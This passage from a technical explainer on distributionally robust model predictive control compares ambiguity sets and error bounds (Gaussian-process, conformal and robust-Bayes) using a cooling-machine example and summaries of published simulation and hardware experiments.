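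The average cost over 500 steps was lowest at a radius of about 0.11, where it was about 13 per cent below the cost at 0.01. At larger radii the cost rose considerably, until it levelled off at a radius of about 1. The true covariance is at a Gelbrich distance of 0.098 from the assumed one, so the best radius was only slightly larger than the smallest one that includes the true covariance. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani chose this covariance to make the disturbance costly, and an engineer would not normally know the distance between the true and assumed covariances in advance.

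The larger example is a standard model of an oil fractionator, with 20 states, three inputs and two disturbances. The true variance of one disturbance was four times the assumed value, which put the true covariance exactly on the boundary of the ambiguity set. The distributionally robust controller reduced the average cost by only 0.2 per cent relative to stochastic MPC. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani conclude that this reduction isn't worth the extra computation. They recommend the method when the disturbances are large, their covariance is poorly known, the target is near a limit, and average cost matters more than settling exactly at the target.

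### What the result leaves open

The three controllers have the same long-run cost, but they may choose different inputs and incur different costs during the transient, before the state reaches X_f. This difference matters little for a refinery that runs for months and more for a rocket landing, which is entirely transient.

The theorem also does not cover chance constraints. Under a chance constraint, the ambiguity set determines the margins, as in the quadrotor test, so planning against the set can lower the risk of a violation even though it raises the average cost.

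The most serious restriction is that the dynamics must be known. Suppose the controller is holding the machine near 8, but the machine's cooler has degraded. At the steady effort of 2, the cooler removes 0.8 units less than the model predicts, and this error has the same sign at every step. Under the feedback u = 2 + 0.618(x − 8), the temperature then settles at about 10.16, above the limit. All three controllers would use this feedback, since a larger ambiguity set for the covariance of w does not change it.

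### How much the robust controller can lose

*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, September 2026) compares a distributionally robust controller with an "oracle" that is given the true noise distribution. The system is linear, has no constraints and runs for a fixed number of steps. The robust controller receives only noisy measurements and uses linear feedback. Its ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball with p = 2 and radius ρ, centred on N recorded noise sequences that each cover the whole run.

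If the ball contains the true distribution, then

robust controller's cost ≤ oracle's cost × [1 + 2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ]

Here β² is the variance of the recorded noise in its most variable direction, and λ is the variance of the true noise in its least variable direction. The bound on the excess cost is roughly 4βρ/λ when the radius ρ is small, and the ρ² term dominates when ρ is larger. With β = λ = 1, the excess is at most 4 per cent for a radius of 0.01, 42 per cent for 0.1 and 600 per cent for 1.

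The proof uses the fact that a quadratic cost depends on zero-mean noise only through its covariance. Every covariance in the ball is within ρ(2β + ρ) of the recorded one, and so within twice that of the true one. This limits how much the oracle's cost can rise under the worst distribution in the ball. The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost, which is at most the oracle's worst-case cost because the robust controller minimizes worst-case cost.

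An engineer can keep the excess below a chosen tolerance by solving the bound for ρ and collecting enough data for a ball of that radius to contain the true distribution with high probability. For an excess of 10 per cent with β = λ = 1, the radius is about 0.025. The number of samples needed grows like 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of noise components over the whole run. With d = 14, as in the paper's simulation, halving the tolerance requires roughly 16,000 times as many samples.

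In practice the controller needs far less data than this. Martin and Belgioioso simulated an unstable system with two states over five steps, using between 50 and 50,000 samples and radii from 0.0001 to 2. With 50 or 100 samples, a small positive radius lowered the true cost because it counteracted overfitting to the few samples. With more data, every increase in the radius raised the cost. At large radii, the cost approached the same value whatever the sample size.

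The simulation did not meet the theorem's conditions, because its Gaussian noise has heavier tails than the theorem allows and even 50,000 samples were far too few for the guarantee to apply. The bound still often held, even when the ball did not contain the true distribution. With ample data and radii above 0.01, it rose with the radius at about the same rate as the measured excess. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the cost grows with the radius than to how much data a controller needs.

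These results are compatible with those of McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani, whose controller measures the state exactly. With a noisy thermometer, the best controller depends on the noise. If the predicted temperature and the thermometer's error both have a variance of 0.02, the best estimate lies halfway between the prediction and the reading. If the thermometer's variance falls to 0.005, the reading should get 80 per cent of the weight. A wrong covariance leads to a worse estimate and a worse input, so an ambiguity set can affect the cost even when no limit is active.

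### The price of caution in the cooling example

At x = 9.5, the original cooling controller applies u = 3 instead of 1.8 if it plans for both coolers. If the cooler is healthy, that is 67 per cent more effort than necessary.

Both controllers use the same average effort in the long run, because a colder machine needs less cooling at the next step. With w = 0, the cautious controller's inputs are 3, 1.33, 2.44 and so on, while the other controller applies 1.8 and then 2 at every later step. In total, the cautious controller uses only 0.8 units more effort.

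If energy use grows with the square of the effort u, the cautious controller permanently uses slightly more energy, because it reacts more strongly to each disturbance. With the recorded variance of 0.02, the average of u² is 4.10 instead of 4.02, an increase of 2 per cent.

This must be weighed against the cost of overheating if the cooler is degraded. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 and running the machine above its limit causes damage worth 100. Caution is then worthwhile if the cooler has more than about a 0.8 per cent chance of being degraded.

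Caution leads to large losses when it restricts what the machine may do. Suppose the operator can raise the workload, which also produces more heat. A cooler known to be healthy, running at full effort, can hold the temperature at or below 10 as long as the machine adds no more than 3.7 units per step. If the cooler may be degraded, the safe limit falls to 2.1. An operator whose cooler is in fact healthy would then give up 43 per cent of the permitted heat load, and replanning would not recover it while the set stays the same.

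However, some conservatism comes from the controller's feedback rather than the ambiguity set. Chen and Doerschel's engine simulation compared tube MPC with a controller that had adjustable feedback, using the same set for both. Under tube MPC, the average combustion timing was later than its target of 7 degrees. The controller with adjustable feedback kept the average close to the target and followed changes in the engine's target load more closely. An engineer who finds a robust controller too cautious should therefore check its feedback before shrinking the set.

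### Computing time

For linear systems with linear constraints, robust and stochastic MPC usually lead to quadratic programs. Planning for the worst covariance in a Gelbrich set turns the problem into a semidefinite program, whose matrix constraints make it considerably slower to solve as the horizon grows.

McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani avoid the semidefinite program with a Newton-type method, which repeats three steps:

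1. Find the worst covariance for the current plan. This splits into a separate small problem for each time step.
2. Hold that covariance fixed and find the best plan for it, which is an ordinary quadratic program.
3. Move the current plan towards the new one, by a step size that the algorithm adjusts as it goes.

Every intermediate plan satisfies the limits, because it lies between two permitted plans and the permitted plans form a convex set. A controller that runs out of time can therefore still safely use the latest plan. In the two-state example, the method typically converged in fewer than five rounds. An older alternative, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, solves a simpler linear program in each round but had not converged after 1,000 rounds. The semidefinite program was faster for horizons of up to five steps, but for horizons of 15 or more the Newton-type method took less than half the time.

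The optimization problem for a Wasserstein set centred on data also grows with the number of samples. The semidefinite program of Martin and Belgioioso has one matrix constraint per sample, so extra data slows the controller down even when it barely improves performance. Chen and Doerschel add constraints to their scheme to ensure recursive feasibility. They warn that a simpler formulation of these constraints, which lists every corner of the disturbance set, would make their number grow exponentially with the number of steps.

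Robust MPC for bounded disturbances has become fast enough for demanding robotic systems. In *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) optimise the trajectory, the feedback and a bound on the linearisation error together. They prove recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for every disturbance within the assumed bound. Each iteration solves a quadratic program for the trajectory, then updates the feedback with a short matrix recursion. In a simulated rocket landing, an iteration took 19.7 milliseconds on average.

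Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, run a similar computation in parallel on a graphics processor. It takes about 20 milliseconds on average for models of a four-legged robot with 61 states and a humanoid with 75. They also tested the trajectory planner on a real four-legged robot, which crossed a field of obstacles without a collision while the controller replanned 50 times a second. The method is fast partly because it does not formally account for linearisation error, which weakens its guarantee. They note that one could add a bound on this error, but this would make the controller more conservative.

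## Getting a trustworthy set from a learned model

The planners described so far take the ambiguity set as given. If the engineer learned the dynamics from data, for example with a neural network, the set has to describe how wrong the learned model may be. Write f for the true dynamics and f̂ for the learned ones. The model error is then

ε(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)

and the controller needs, for each x and u, a region E(x, u) that contains this error. A low average error on test data is not enough, because the plan may lead to one of the few places where the error is large.

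### What the set has to cover

A safety guarantee requires the region to contain the real error at every state and input the controller may reach. In tube planning, that means every point in the tube, not just the planned trajectory at its centre. The requirement is partly circular, because larger regions widen the tube, and a wider tube contains more points where the regions must contain the error.

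As with chance constraints, a guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for a whole plan. If the error has a 10 per cent chance of falling outside its region at each of 15 steps, then in the worst case every plan contains at least one such miss. To guarantee 90 per cent for the whole plan, however the misses depend on each other, a designer can divide the 10 per cent equally among the steps, which allows each a miss probability of about 0.67 per cent.

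Replanning weakens the guarantee further. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) aim for a miss probability of 0.67 per cent per step in a controller with a 15-step horizon. They prove that the probability that the first steps of all its plans are safe is at least one minus the sum of those steps' miss probabilities. Even if every step meets its target, this guarantee falls to 90 per cent after 15 plans and to zero after 150. The guarantee falls because the bound adds up the worst cases, which does not imply that the system becomes more dangerous.

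A guarantee about the whole error function avoids this addition. If the cooler's θ is constant, the set from 0.6 to 1 contains it either at every step of every plan or at none. A 95 per cent probability that the set contains θ therefore applies to a year of operation as well as to one step. Such a guarantee requires a strong assumption about the form of the error.

### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted to measurements, it gives a predicted error μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) at every point z = (x, u). The standard deviation is small near the data and grows farther from them. A kernel k(z, z′) specifies how strongly the errors at two points are correlated.

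*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) uses a typical bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error function g satisfies

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β · σ(z) for all z at once, where

√β = B + √(ln det(I + K/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points, λ is a noise parameter, and B is an upper limit on the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel generates. Large or rough functions have a large norm. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) builds its set of plausible dynamics from bounds of this form.

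The bound holds for all z at once, so it covers every plan and replan made with the same data. But the engineer must know B. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) states that the worst-case model error is impossible to estimate in general, and assumes a kernel and a known B to make the estimate possible. According to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), the problem of finding such a B remains largely unsolved, and it is unclear how data could verify one.

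The earlier worn cooler, whose cooling per unit of effort drops from 1 to 0.6 beyond u = 1, shows why. At u = 4, a model that assumes a healthy cooler overestimates the cooling by 1.2. Suppose the kernel is exp(−|u − u′|) and the engineer has so many records with u ≤ 1 that noise no longer matters there. Beyond u = 1, the bound on the error is then

B · √(1 − e^(−2(u−1)))

The true error function has a norm of about 1.3. With B = 1.3, the controller applies about 3.1 at x = 9.5, which is safe. With B = 0.3, it applies 2.08 and the temperature can reach 10.15. Nobody could tell from the records that B = 0.3 is too small, because an error of zero at every recorded point is compatible with any B.

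The kernel can be wrong too. The popular squared-exponential kernel, the main example in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), fails here for every B. The functions in its space are so smooth that if one is zero for all u below 1, it is zero everywhere.

Assuming instead that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process removes the need for B. According to the survey, this helps most with smooth kernels, whose RKHS is small compared with the range of functions the process can produce. However, the resulting probability is an average over functions drawn from the prior, and a particular machine has only one error function. The survey therefore recommends non-Bayesian bounds for applications that need robust safety guarantees.

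Bounds can differ in usefulness even when their assumptions are correct. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three bounds on a simulated one-dimensional control problem, where the controller had the lowest success rate with the oldest bound.

### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data and estimate the error from the spread of their predictions. This is simple and works with any kind of network, but the networks can agree and still be wrong. Five linear models fitted to the worn cooler's records from u ≤ 1 would agree closely at u = 1.8, and all would overestimate the cooling by 0.32. A credal neural network has the same weakness if all its members extrapolate in the same way.

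An ensemble's spread can still be a useful warning signal once calibrated against real errors. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 controller by Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager that calibrates the spread this way and switches to a safe fallback policy when the system leaves familiar conditions.

### Confidence regions and credible regions

When a system has a finite number of states, its model consists of transition probabilities, which engineers can estimate by counting observed transitions. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) studies robust Markov decision processes of this kind. It assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst-case transition probabilities can vary independently for each state and action.

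A frequentist confidence region must contain the true transition probabilities in at least a fraction 1 − δ of all data sets that might have occurred, whatever those probabilities are. A standard choice is the total variation ball described earlier, with δ divided equally among all state-action pairs. In one published example, an action can lead to three states, and in ten trials it led to them 3, 2 and 5 times. With three states, one action and δ = 10 per cent, the ball's radius is 0.52, so ten trials barely narrow down the possibilities.

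A Bayesian credible region contains the true probabilities with posterior probability 1 − δ, given the observed data. With a uniform prior in the same example, a radius of about 0.3 is enough. The region is smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee depends on the prior, and with a bad prior the region can miss the true probabilities with a frequency far above δ.

### A safe estimate without a confidence region

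Petrik and Russell's main point is that both kinds of region are larger than necessary if the engineer only wants a safe estimate of a policy's return, a number that the true return is unlikely to fall below. Suppose ending in state 3 is worth 1 and ending in either of the other two states is worth 0. The expected value is then the probability of state 3, whose posterior mean is 0.46. The worst distribution in the credible region gives state 3 a probability of 0.16, but under the posterior the probability is above 0.22 with the required confidence, so 0.22 is already a safe estimate.

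An ambiguity set that contains only the distribution (0.45, 0.33, 0.22) produces this estimate. That distribution is almost certainly not the true one, so the set is useless as a confidence region, but the estimate is still safe. Petrik and Russell prove that a set gives a safe estimate for particular state values exactly when it contains at least one distribution that is pessimistic enough for those values. A confidence region instead gives safe estimates for every possible assignment of state values and every policy at the same time.

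The smaller set is built for particular state values and may not be safe for others. If state 1 were worth 2, state 2 worth 1 and state 3 nothing, the same single distribution would give 1.23, well above the posterior mean of 0.85. In a full decision problem, the values of the states also depend on the policy, which depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm therefore builds a set that is safe for some candidate values, finds the best policy for that set, and, if the set isn't safe for the resulting values, adds them to the candidates and repeats. The algorithm may not terminate, in which case the engineer can fall back on credible regions.

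The tests used only simulated data. The first used 200 data sets from a one-step problem with five possible next states, with a target of 95 per cent confidence. Estimates based on confidence and credible regions never exceeded the true return, so these regions were more cautious than necessary. Estimates based on the tailored sets exceeded it in about 5 per cent of cases, as intended. In two multi-step problems, none of the robust methods overestimated the return, so even the tailored sets were too cautious there.

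This saving has limited use for MPC, because a safe estimate of expected return does not ensure that the state stays within a hard limit, and a controller that changes its objective needs a new set.

### Conformal prediction with nine records

Conformal prediction bounds the model's error using a high quantile of the errors measured on a calibration set, which must be separate from the training data. It needs no kernel, prior or noise distribution.

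Suppose an engineer has recorded nine absolute prediction errors for the cooling machine: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28. For n records and a permitted miss probability α, the bound is the r-th smallest error, where r is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With α = 20 per cent, r = 8 and the bound is 0.24. With α = 10 per cent, r = 9 and the bound is 0.28. With α = 5 per cent, r = 10, but there are only nine records, so the bound is infinite.

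The calculation works if the new error and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable. The new error then has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, and otherwise it is at most 0.28. To reduce this chance to the 0.67 per cent per step in the earlier example, the engineer would need at least 149 records.

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new errors. About one in ten sets of nine records will produce a bound that covers less than 77 per cent of future errors. The coverage is also an average over operating conditions, so the bound may be too wide in most of them and too narrow in the one that matters.

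### How feedback breaks the calibration

Suppose the nine records come from the worn cooler at u ≤ 1, where the model is correct, and w is uniform over its usual range. The bound of 0.28 then covers 93 per cent of further errors in that region. At x = 9.5, the controller uses this bound and applies u = 1.78. The cooler removes 0.31 less than the model predicts, so the bound covers the error only 45 per cent of the time, and the temperature exceeds 10 the rest of the time.

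The calibration failed because the controller used it to choose an input unlike those in the records, which caused a distribution shift. Even without such a shift, successive errors in a control loop are often related, because each action depends on earlier measurements and affects the next state.

Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data*, simulated a controller that began with no model and one input known to be safe. As it ran, it trained a small neural network, collected the network's prediction errors and built a Wasserstein ball around their distribution. The controller used the worst distribution in the ball to set how far its plan had to stay from a limit.

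The first test was to charge a battery quickly while keeping its voltage below 3.6 volts. Over ten runs, the controller broke the limit in 0.68 per cent of steps, compared with 12.22 per cent for the same controller without the ball, and charging took about 4 per cent longer. However, one run broke the limit in 4 per cent of steps, above the permitted 2.5 per cent. In a second test, where a vehicle had to avoid obstacles, adding the ball reduced violations from 5.19 to 0.06 per cent of steps.

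The theory behind the ball assumes that the errors are samples from one fixed distribution, but the network and its operating conditions keep changing. In an additional battery run, the calculated margin briefly reached 14.24, which would have left no feasible plan. Kandel and Moura capped the margin at 0.4 so the controller could continue, and acknowledge that the safety guarantee may not hold in such situations.

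### Adjusting the error rate or the weights

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the quantile as the controller runs. If α is the target miss rate, the controller uses α_k at step k and then sets

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k)

where e_k is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_k and widens the next interval. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combine this rule with intervals that can be wider on one side than on the other. In 100 simulated runs for each of three noise types, their mobile robot and quadrotor never hit an obstacle. Without the intervals, the mobile robot failed in every run and the quadrotor in more than half.

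The theorem, however, only limits the average miss rate over time. With α = η = 5 per cent and α_k starting at 5 per cent, the average over 100 steps is at most 7 per cent. After 93 steps without a miss, α_k will have risen to 28 per cent and the interval will have narrowed. Six misses in a row are then possible, and they may occur while the robot is passing an obstacle.

Weighted conformal prediction instead gives more weight to calibration records near the planned point. Srinivasan and colleagues give a record at distance d the weight ρᵈ, with ρ between 0 and 1, and the unknown new error a weight of 1, then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The controller treats the new error as infinite when computing the quantile, so the bound becomes infinite if the nearby records have too little total weight.

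Suppose ρ = 0.5 and nine records all lie at a distance of 0.8. The new error then has 16 per cent of the total weight, which exceeds α = 10 per cent, so the bound is infinite. With 90 records at the same distance, the new error's share falls to 2 per cent and the bound becomes finite, although none of the records is any closer. More data from the wrong region can therefore make the controller less conservative even when those data add no relevant information.

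The coverage guarantee accounts for this by subtracting a gap from 1 − α. The gap is a weighted average, over the records, of how much the error distribution at each record differs from the one at the planned point. To bound the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes with distance at no more than a known rate. Like B for a Gaussian process, this rate applies to places where the engineer has no data.

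| Source of the set | What the guarantee covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GP bound with known B | All points at once | The error function lies in the kernel's RKHS with norm at most B |
| Bayesian GP bound | All points at once, on average over the prior | The error function is a draw from the GP |
| Ensemble spread alone | Nothing | None that would give a guarantee |
| Confidence region | All transition probabilities at once | Independent samples |
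| Credible region | All transition probabilities at once, given the data | The prior and likelihood are right |
| Conformal prediction | One new error | Exchangeability |
| Weighted conformal prediction | One new error, minus a gap | The error distribution changes gradually |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Long-run average | None about the distribution |

### A car and a quadcopter outside their training data

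Srinivasan and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction in simulation. One neural network learned the dynamics, and a second learned the typical size and shape of the first one's errors. Conformal prediction then scaled that shape into an ellipsoid for each step of the plan. The planner built a tube from these ellipsoids and used system level synthesis to optimise the trajectory and feedback together. It also added each new measurement to the calibration set.

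The comparison included a controller that used the learned model without margins and one that replaced the ellipsoids with balls. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded.

| Simulated test | No margins | Balls | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car within its training region | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Car crossing a strip without training data | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Quadcopter near an obstacle with untrained surroundings | 4 | – | 8 |

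The researchers changed the dynamics in the untrained regions, for instance by making the car steer towards the obstacle. One of the quadcopter's two failures with ellipsoids was a numerical problem that caused no collision. If two controllers were equally reliable, a result at least as favourable as 8 against 4 would still occur about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. With the margins, planning a step for the quadcopter took 222 milliseconds instead of 63.

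A further test measured coverage, or how often the car's error stayed inside the ellipsoid. Within the training region, it did so more than 99.33 per cent of the time, as the theory required. When the car started outside that region, the errors at first lay outside the ellipsoid and came back inside only as new data arrived. Larger initial calibration sets, of up to 4,250 points, made coverage worse and the tubes narrower, as in the example with 90 distant records. The car still reached its goal reliably, but its first steps lacked the coverage on which the guarantee depends.

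The theorem also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the system visits, but the planner uses these data to decide where to go. The implementation leaves out the linearisation error to save time.

### Certifying a switch to a backup controller

A safety filter overrides the main controller only when necessary. The filter in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) searches for the latest time at which the system can still switch safely to a backup controller. For each candidate time, it simulates the system under many disturbance sequences drawn from an assumed distribution and counts how many lead to unsafe outcomes.

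To protect against errors in that distribution, the filter considers a Wasserstein ball of radius β with p = ∞, in which no disturbance sequence can move further than β. If moving a sequence by one unit changes its distance to danger by at most L, moving it by β changes that distance by at most Lβ. The filter therefore counts a simulated run as unsafe if it comes within Lβ of danger. It converts the number of unsafe runs into an upper confidence limit on the failure probability and accepts the switching time if this limit is low enough.

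This method works with nonlinear dynamics and disturbances of any form, but the proof assumes that the engineer knows β and L and has a verified backup controller. If β is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

They tested the filter on a simulated racing car and a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with 50 trials each. The car drove half a lap of the Barcelona circuit, with model errors taken from recorded laps in a driving simulator. The filter raised the share of safe runs from 76 to 92 per cent and lowered the average speed by less than 2 per cent. The F-16 flew low through a narrow canyon in turbulence. The filter raised its share of safe flights from 40 to 88 per cent and lowered its average speed from 200 to 194 metres per second. The car's backup controller followed the centre of the track slowly, and the jet's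 climbed out of the canyon. The researchers designed both controllers by hand and did not verify them, so the theorem does not fully apply to either test.

The F-16 failed in 12 per cent of its flights, although the filter allowed a failure probability of 5 per cent. Besides the unverified backup, one reason may be that the 5 per cent applies to each decision rather than to a whole flight. In tests with a simpler simulated car, single decisions were correct in at least 94 per cent of 100 trials at every setting, above the required 90 per cent. But with a permitted failure probability of 10 per cent per decision and a small radius, only 80 per cent of 25 complete runs were safe. With 1 per cent per decision, 96 per cent were safe, but the car used its backup controller constantly and never reached its goal. Cherenson and colleagues note that a guarantee for a whole run would require stricter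 limits over time and make the filter more conservative.

### Sampling from a belief, in simulation and in flight

If the unknown quantities are a few physical parameters, a controller can sample them from its posterior. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this within model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random input sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those that better meet the control objective. The controller simulates each sequence under several sampled parameter values and applies the conformal quantile to the closest approach to danger. It also optimises a backup trajectory in parallel, purely for safety, and uses it whenever the main plan fails this safety test.

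The controller draws the samples independently from its own belief, so they are exchangeable, but the quantile corrects only for the limited number of samples. Vahs and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the belief matches the true distribution. For example, if the cooling controller is 95 per cent sure that its cooler is healthy and tests u = 1.8 at x = 9.5 with nine samples, there is a 63 per cent chance that all nine samples have a healthy cooler. The plan then passes at the 90 per cent level, even though it overheats the machine every time if the cooler is degraded.

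In simulation, the researchers varied a quadrotor's mass and moment of inertia by up to 50 per cent. Their controller stayed safe in all 100 runs of three laps each. A controller that assumed the standard values stayed safe in 10 runs, and one that kept its original prior throughout stayed safe in 74. The result for the fixed prior shows that a wide set can fail too, because there may be no single plan that works for all its members. A Gaussian-process controller succeeded in 78 runs. It updated its model only between laps, and the researchers suspect that on the second lap it left the region its data covered.

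The car, quadcopter, racing, F-16 and battery results are all simulations, but Vahs and colleagues also flew their controller on hardware. A 41-gram Crazyflie quadrotor carried a 23-gram load on a cable around an indoor course with three obstacles. The cable was 0.52 metres long, but the controller was given only a range of 0.3 to 0.9 metres. At first the quadrotor took wide detours. After one lap it began to fly under one obstacle, and after two laps it began to fly over another, without any collisions.

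These shortcuts required a suitable model. When the controller estimated only the cable's length and ignored the damping of the swinging load, it overestimated the length and never took the shortcuts. With damping included, it underestimated the length, which is the more dangerous mistake when flying over an obstacle. The true length was still within its estimated range, so the controller continued to allow for it.

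## Updating a set of priors and likelihoods by Bayes' rule

A wide ambiguity set makes a controller cautious, and measurements can show that some of this caution is unnecessary. A robust-Bayes update applies Bayes' rule to every combination of a prior and a likelihood from their sets and keeps all the resulting posteriors. The controller can then act on the upper probability of a dangerous condition, which is the largest probability any of these posteriors gives it. The sets usually have infinitely many members, so the controller needs a formula for the upper probability.

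### A bound on the posterior

Let A be the event of interest, for example that the cooler is degraded, and let Aᶜ be its complement. For a prior P and a likelihood L, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) = a/(a + b) = 1/(1 + b/a)

where a is the integral of L(θ) over A, weighted by the prior, and b is the same integral over Aᶜ. With only two possible coolers, a and b are simply prior times likelihood for each. The posterior is largest when b/a is smallest.

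Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane used this in 1990 to bound the posterior for a set of priors and a single likelihood. The ratio b/a cannot be smaller than the lowest b that any prior in the set allows, divided by the highest a. Caprio, Sale and colleagues extend the argument to a set of likelihoods. Write L̄(θ) and L̲(θ) for the highest and lowest likelihood in the set at each θ. Then

upper posterior of A ≤ a*/(a* + b*), where

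a* = supremum over P of ∫_A L̄(θ) dP(θ)

b* = infimum over P of ∫_Aᶜ L̲(θ) dP(θ)

With a single likelihood, L̄ and L̲ are equal and the formula reduces to Wasserman and Kadane's. The lower posterior of A is one minus the upper posterior of Aᶜ.

### One normal reading

Suppose the cooling machine has a sensor that reports either "normal" or "alarm". The engineer gives degradation a prior probability of 0.1. A normal reading has probability 0.8 if the machine is healthy and 0.2 if it is degraded. To allow for errors in these numbers, the engineer contaminates the prior by 0.05 and the likelihood by 0.1. As before, contamination of size ε replaces a probability p with the range from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε.

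| Probability | Single model | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, before the reading | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| Normal reading from a healthy cooler | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.820 |
| Normal reading from a degraded cooler | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.280 |
| Degraded, after one normal reading | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.062 |

The upper posterior combines the highest prior for degradation with the likelihoods that most favour it:

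0.145 × 0.28/(0.145 × 0.28 + 0.855 × 0.72) = 0.062

Suppose the controller ignores any condition with a probability below 5 per cent. With the single model, it ignores degradation and applies u = 1.8 at x = 9.5. With the upper posterior, it plans for both coolers and applies u = 3. As before, only u = 3 is safe if the cooler is degraded.

Contaminating only the prior gives an upper posterior of 4.1 per cent, and so does contaminating only the likelihood. Neither contamination alone would have changed the input, so an engineer who checks one assumption at a time would wrongly conclude that the decision is robust.

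### When the bound is exact

The bound combines the highest a with the lowest b, and it is exact only if a single pair of prior and likelihood in the set gives both values.

For the priors, a sufficient condition is that the upper probability P̄ is concave, which means that

P̄(A ∪ B) ≤ P̄(A) + P̄(B) − P̄(A ∩ B)

for all events A and B. Contaminated priors meet this condition, and it is easy to see why the bound is exact for them. The worst prior puts all of its contamination on the value of θ in A with the highest L̄. This makes a as large as possible and, because none of the contamination falls in Aᶜ, it also makes b as small as possible.

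Caprio, Sale and colleagues also require the set of priors to be the core of its upper probability, which means the set must contain every distribution that gives no event more than that event's upper probability. The core can be much larger than the set the engineer started with. Suppose one expert thinks the cooler is degraded with probability 20 per cent and otherwise healthy. Another gives 10 per cent to degraded, 50 per cent to healthy and 40 per cent to a complete failure, which never produces a normal reading. With the single-model likelihoods, the posterior probability of degradation after a normal reading is 5.9 per cent for the first expert and 4.8 per cent for the second. Any mixture of their priors gives a value in between. But the core also contains a prior with 20 per cent on degraded, 50 per cent on healthy and 30 per cent on failure, which gives a posterior of 9.1 per cent.

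These conditions make the calculation simpler. When P̄ is concave, the search over priors reduces to a Choquet integral, which needs only the upper probability. For example, if L̄ is 0.28 for mild degradation and 0.1 for severe degradation, then a* is 0.1 times the upper probability of any degradation plus 0.18 times the upper probability of mild degradation.

The condition on the likelihoods is more restrictive. The set must contain the worst-case likelihood, which equals L̄ for every θ in A and L̲ for every θ outside it. This amounts to choosing the worst likelihood separately for each parameter value, much like the rectangularity assumption for transition probabilities. Caprio, Sale and colleagues take for granted in their proof that the set contains this likelihood, but many realistic sets do not.

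Suppose the doubt about the sensor comes from a fault that makes it ignore the cooler in 10 per cent of readings and report "normal" with some unknown frequency r. The same r then applies to both coolers. A high r makes a normal reading more probable from a degraded cooler, but also from a healthy one. The worst value is r = 1, which gives

0.145 × 0.28/(0.145 × 0.28 + 0.855 × 0.82) = 0.055

The formula's 0.062 is still a valid upper bound for this set, but no member of the set reaches it.

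### How contamination slows learning and then stops it

A controller receives many readings, so the posterior from each update must serve as the prior for the next. Wasserman and Kadane showed that, with a single likelihood, a concave upper prior gives a concave upper posterior. Caprio, Sale and colleagues state the same result for a set of likelihoods, which would let the controller apply the exact formula at every step.

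The proof has a gap. It applies the single-likelihood result to the spliced likelihood, but the splice depends on the event A, and concavity compares the probabilities of four events, each of which may need a different splice. The gap does not affect the cooling example, because every upper probability is concave when there are only two possible conditions.

With two conditions, each normal reading multiplies the highest odds of degradation by the same factor:

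[0.2(1 − η) + η]/[0.8(1 − η)]

where η is the contamination of the likelihood. The table shows the resulting upper posterior, starting from 14.5 per cent.

| Contamination η | Factor per normal reading | After 1 reading | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4.1% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 6.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 8.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 11.8% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
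| 0.375 | 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 15.5% | 16.6% | 20.2% |

With η = 0.1, a second normal reading brings the upper posterior below 5 per cent, and the controller returns to u = 1.8. With η = 0.3, this takes five readings. At η = 0.375, a normal reading may be equally probable from either cooler, so normal readings do not lower the upper posterior, however many there are. When η is above 0.375, each normal reading raises the upper posterior.

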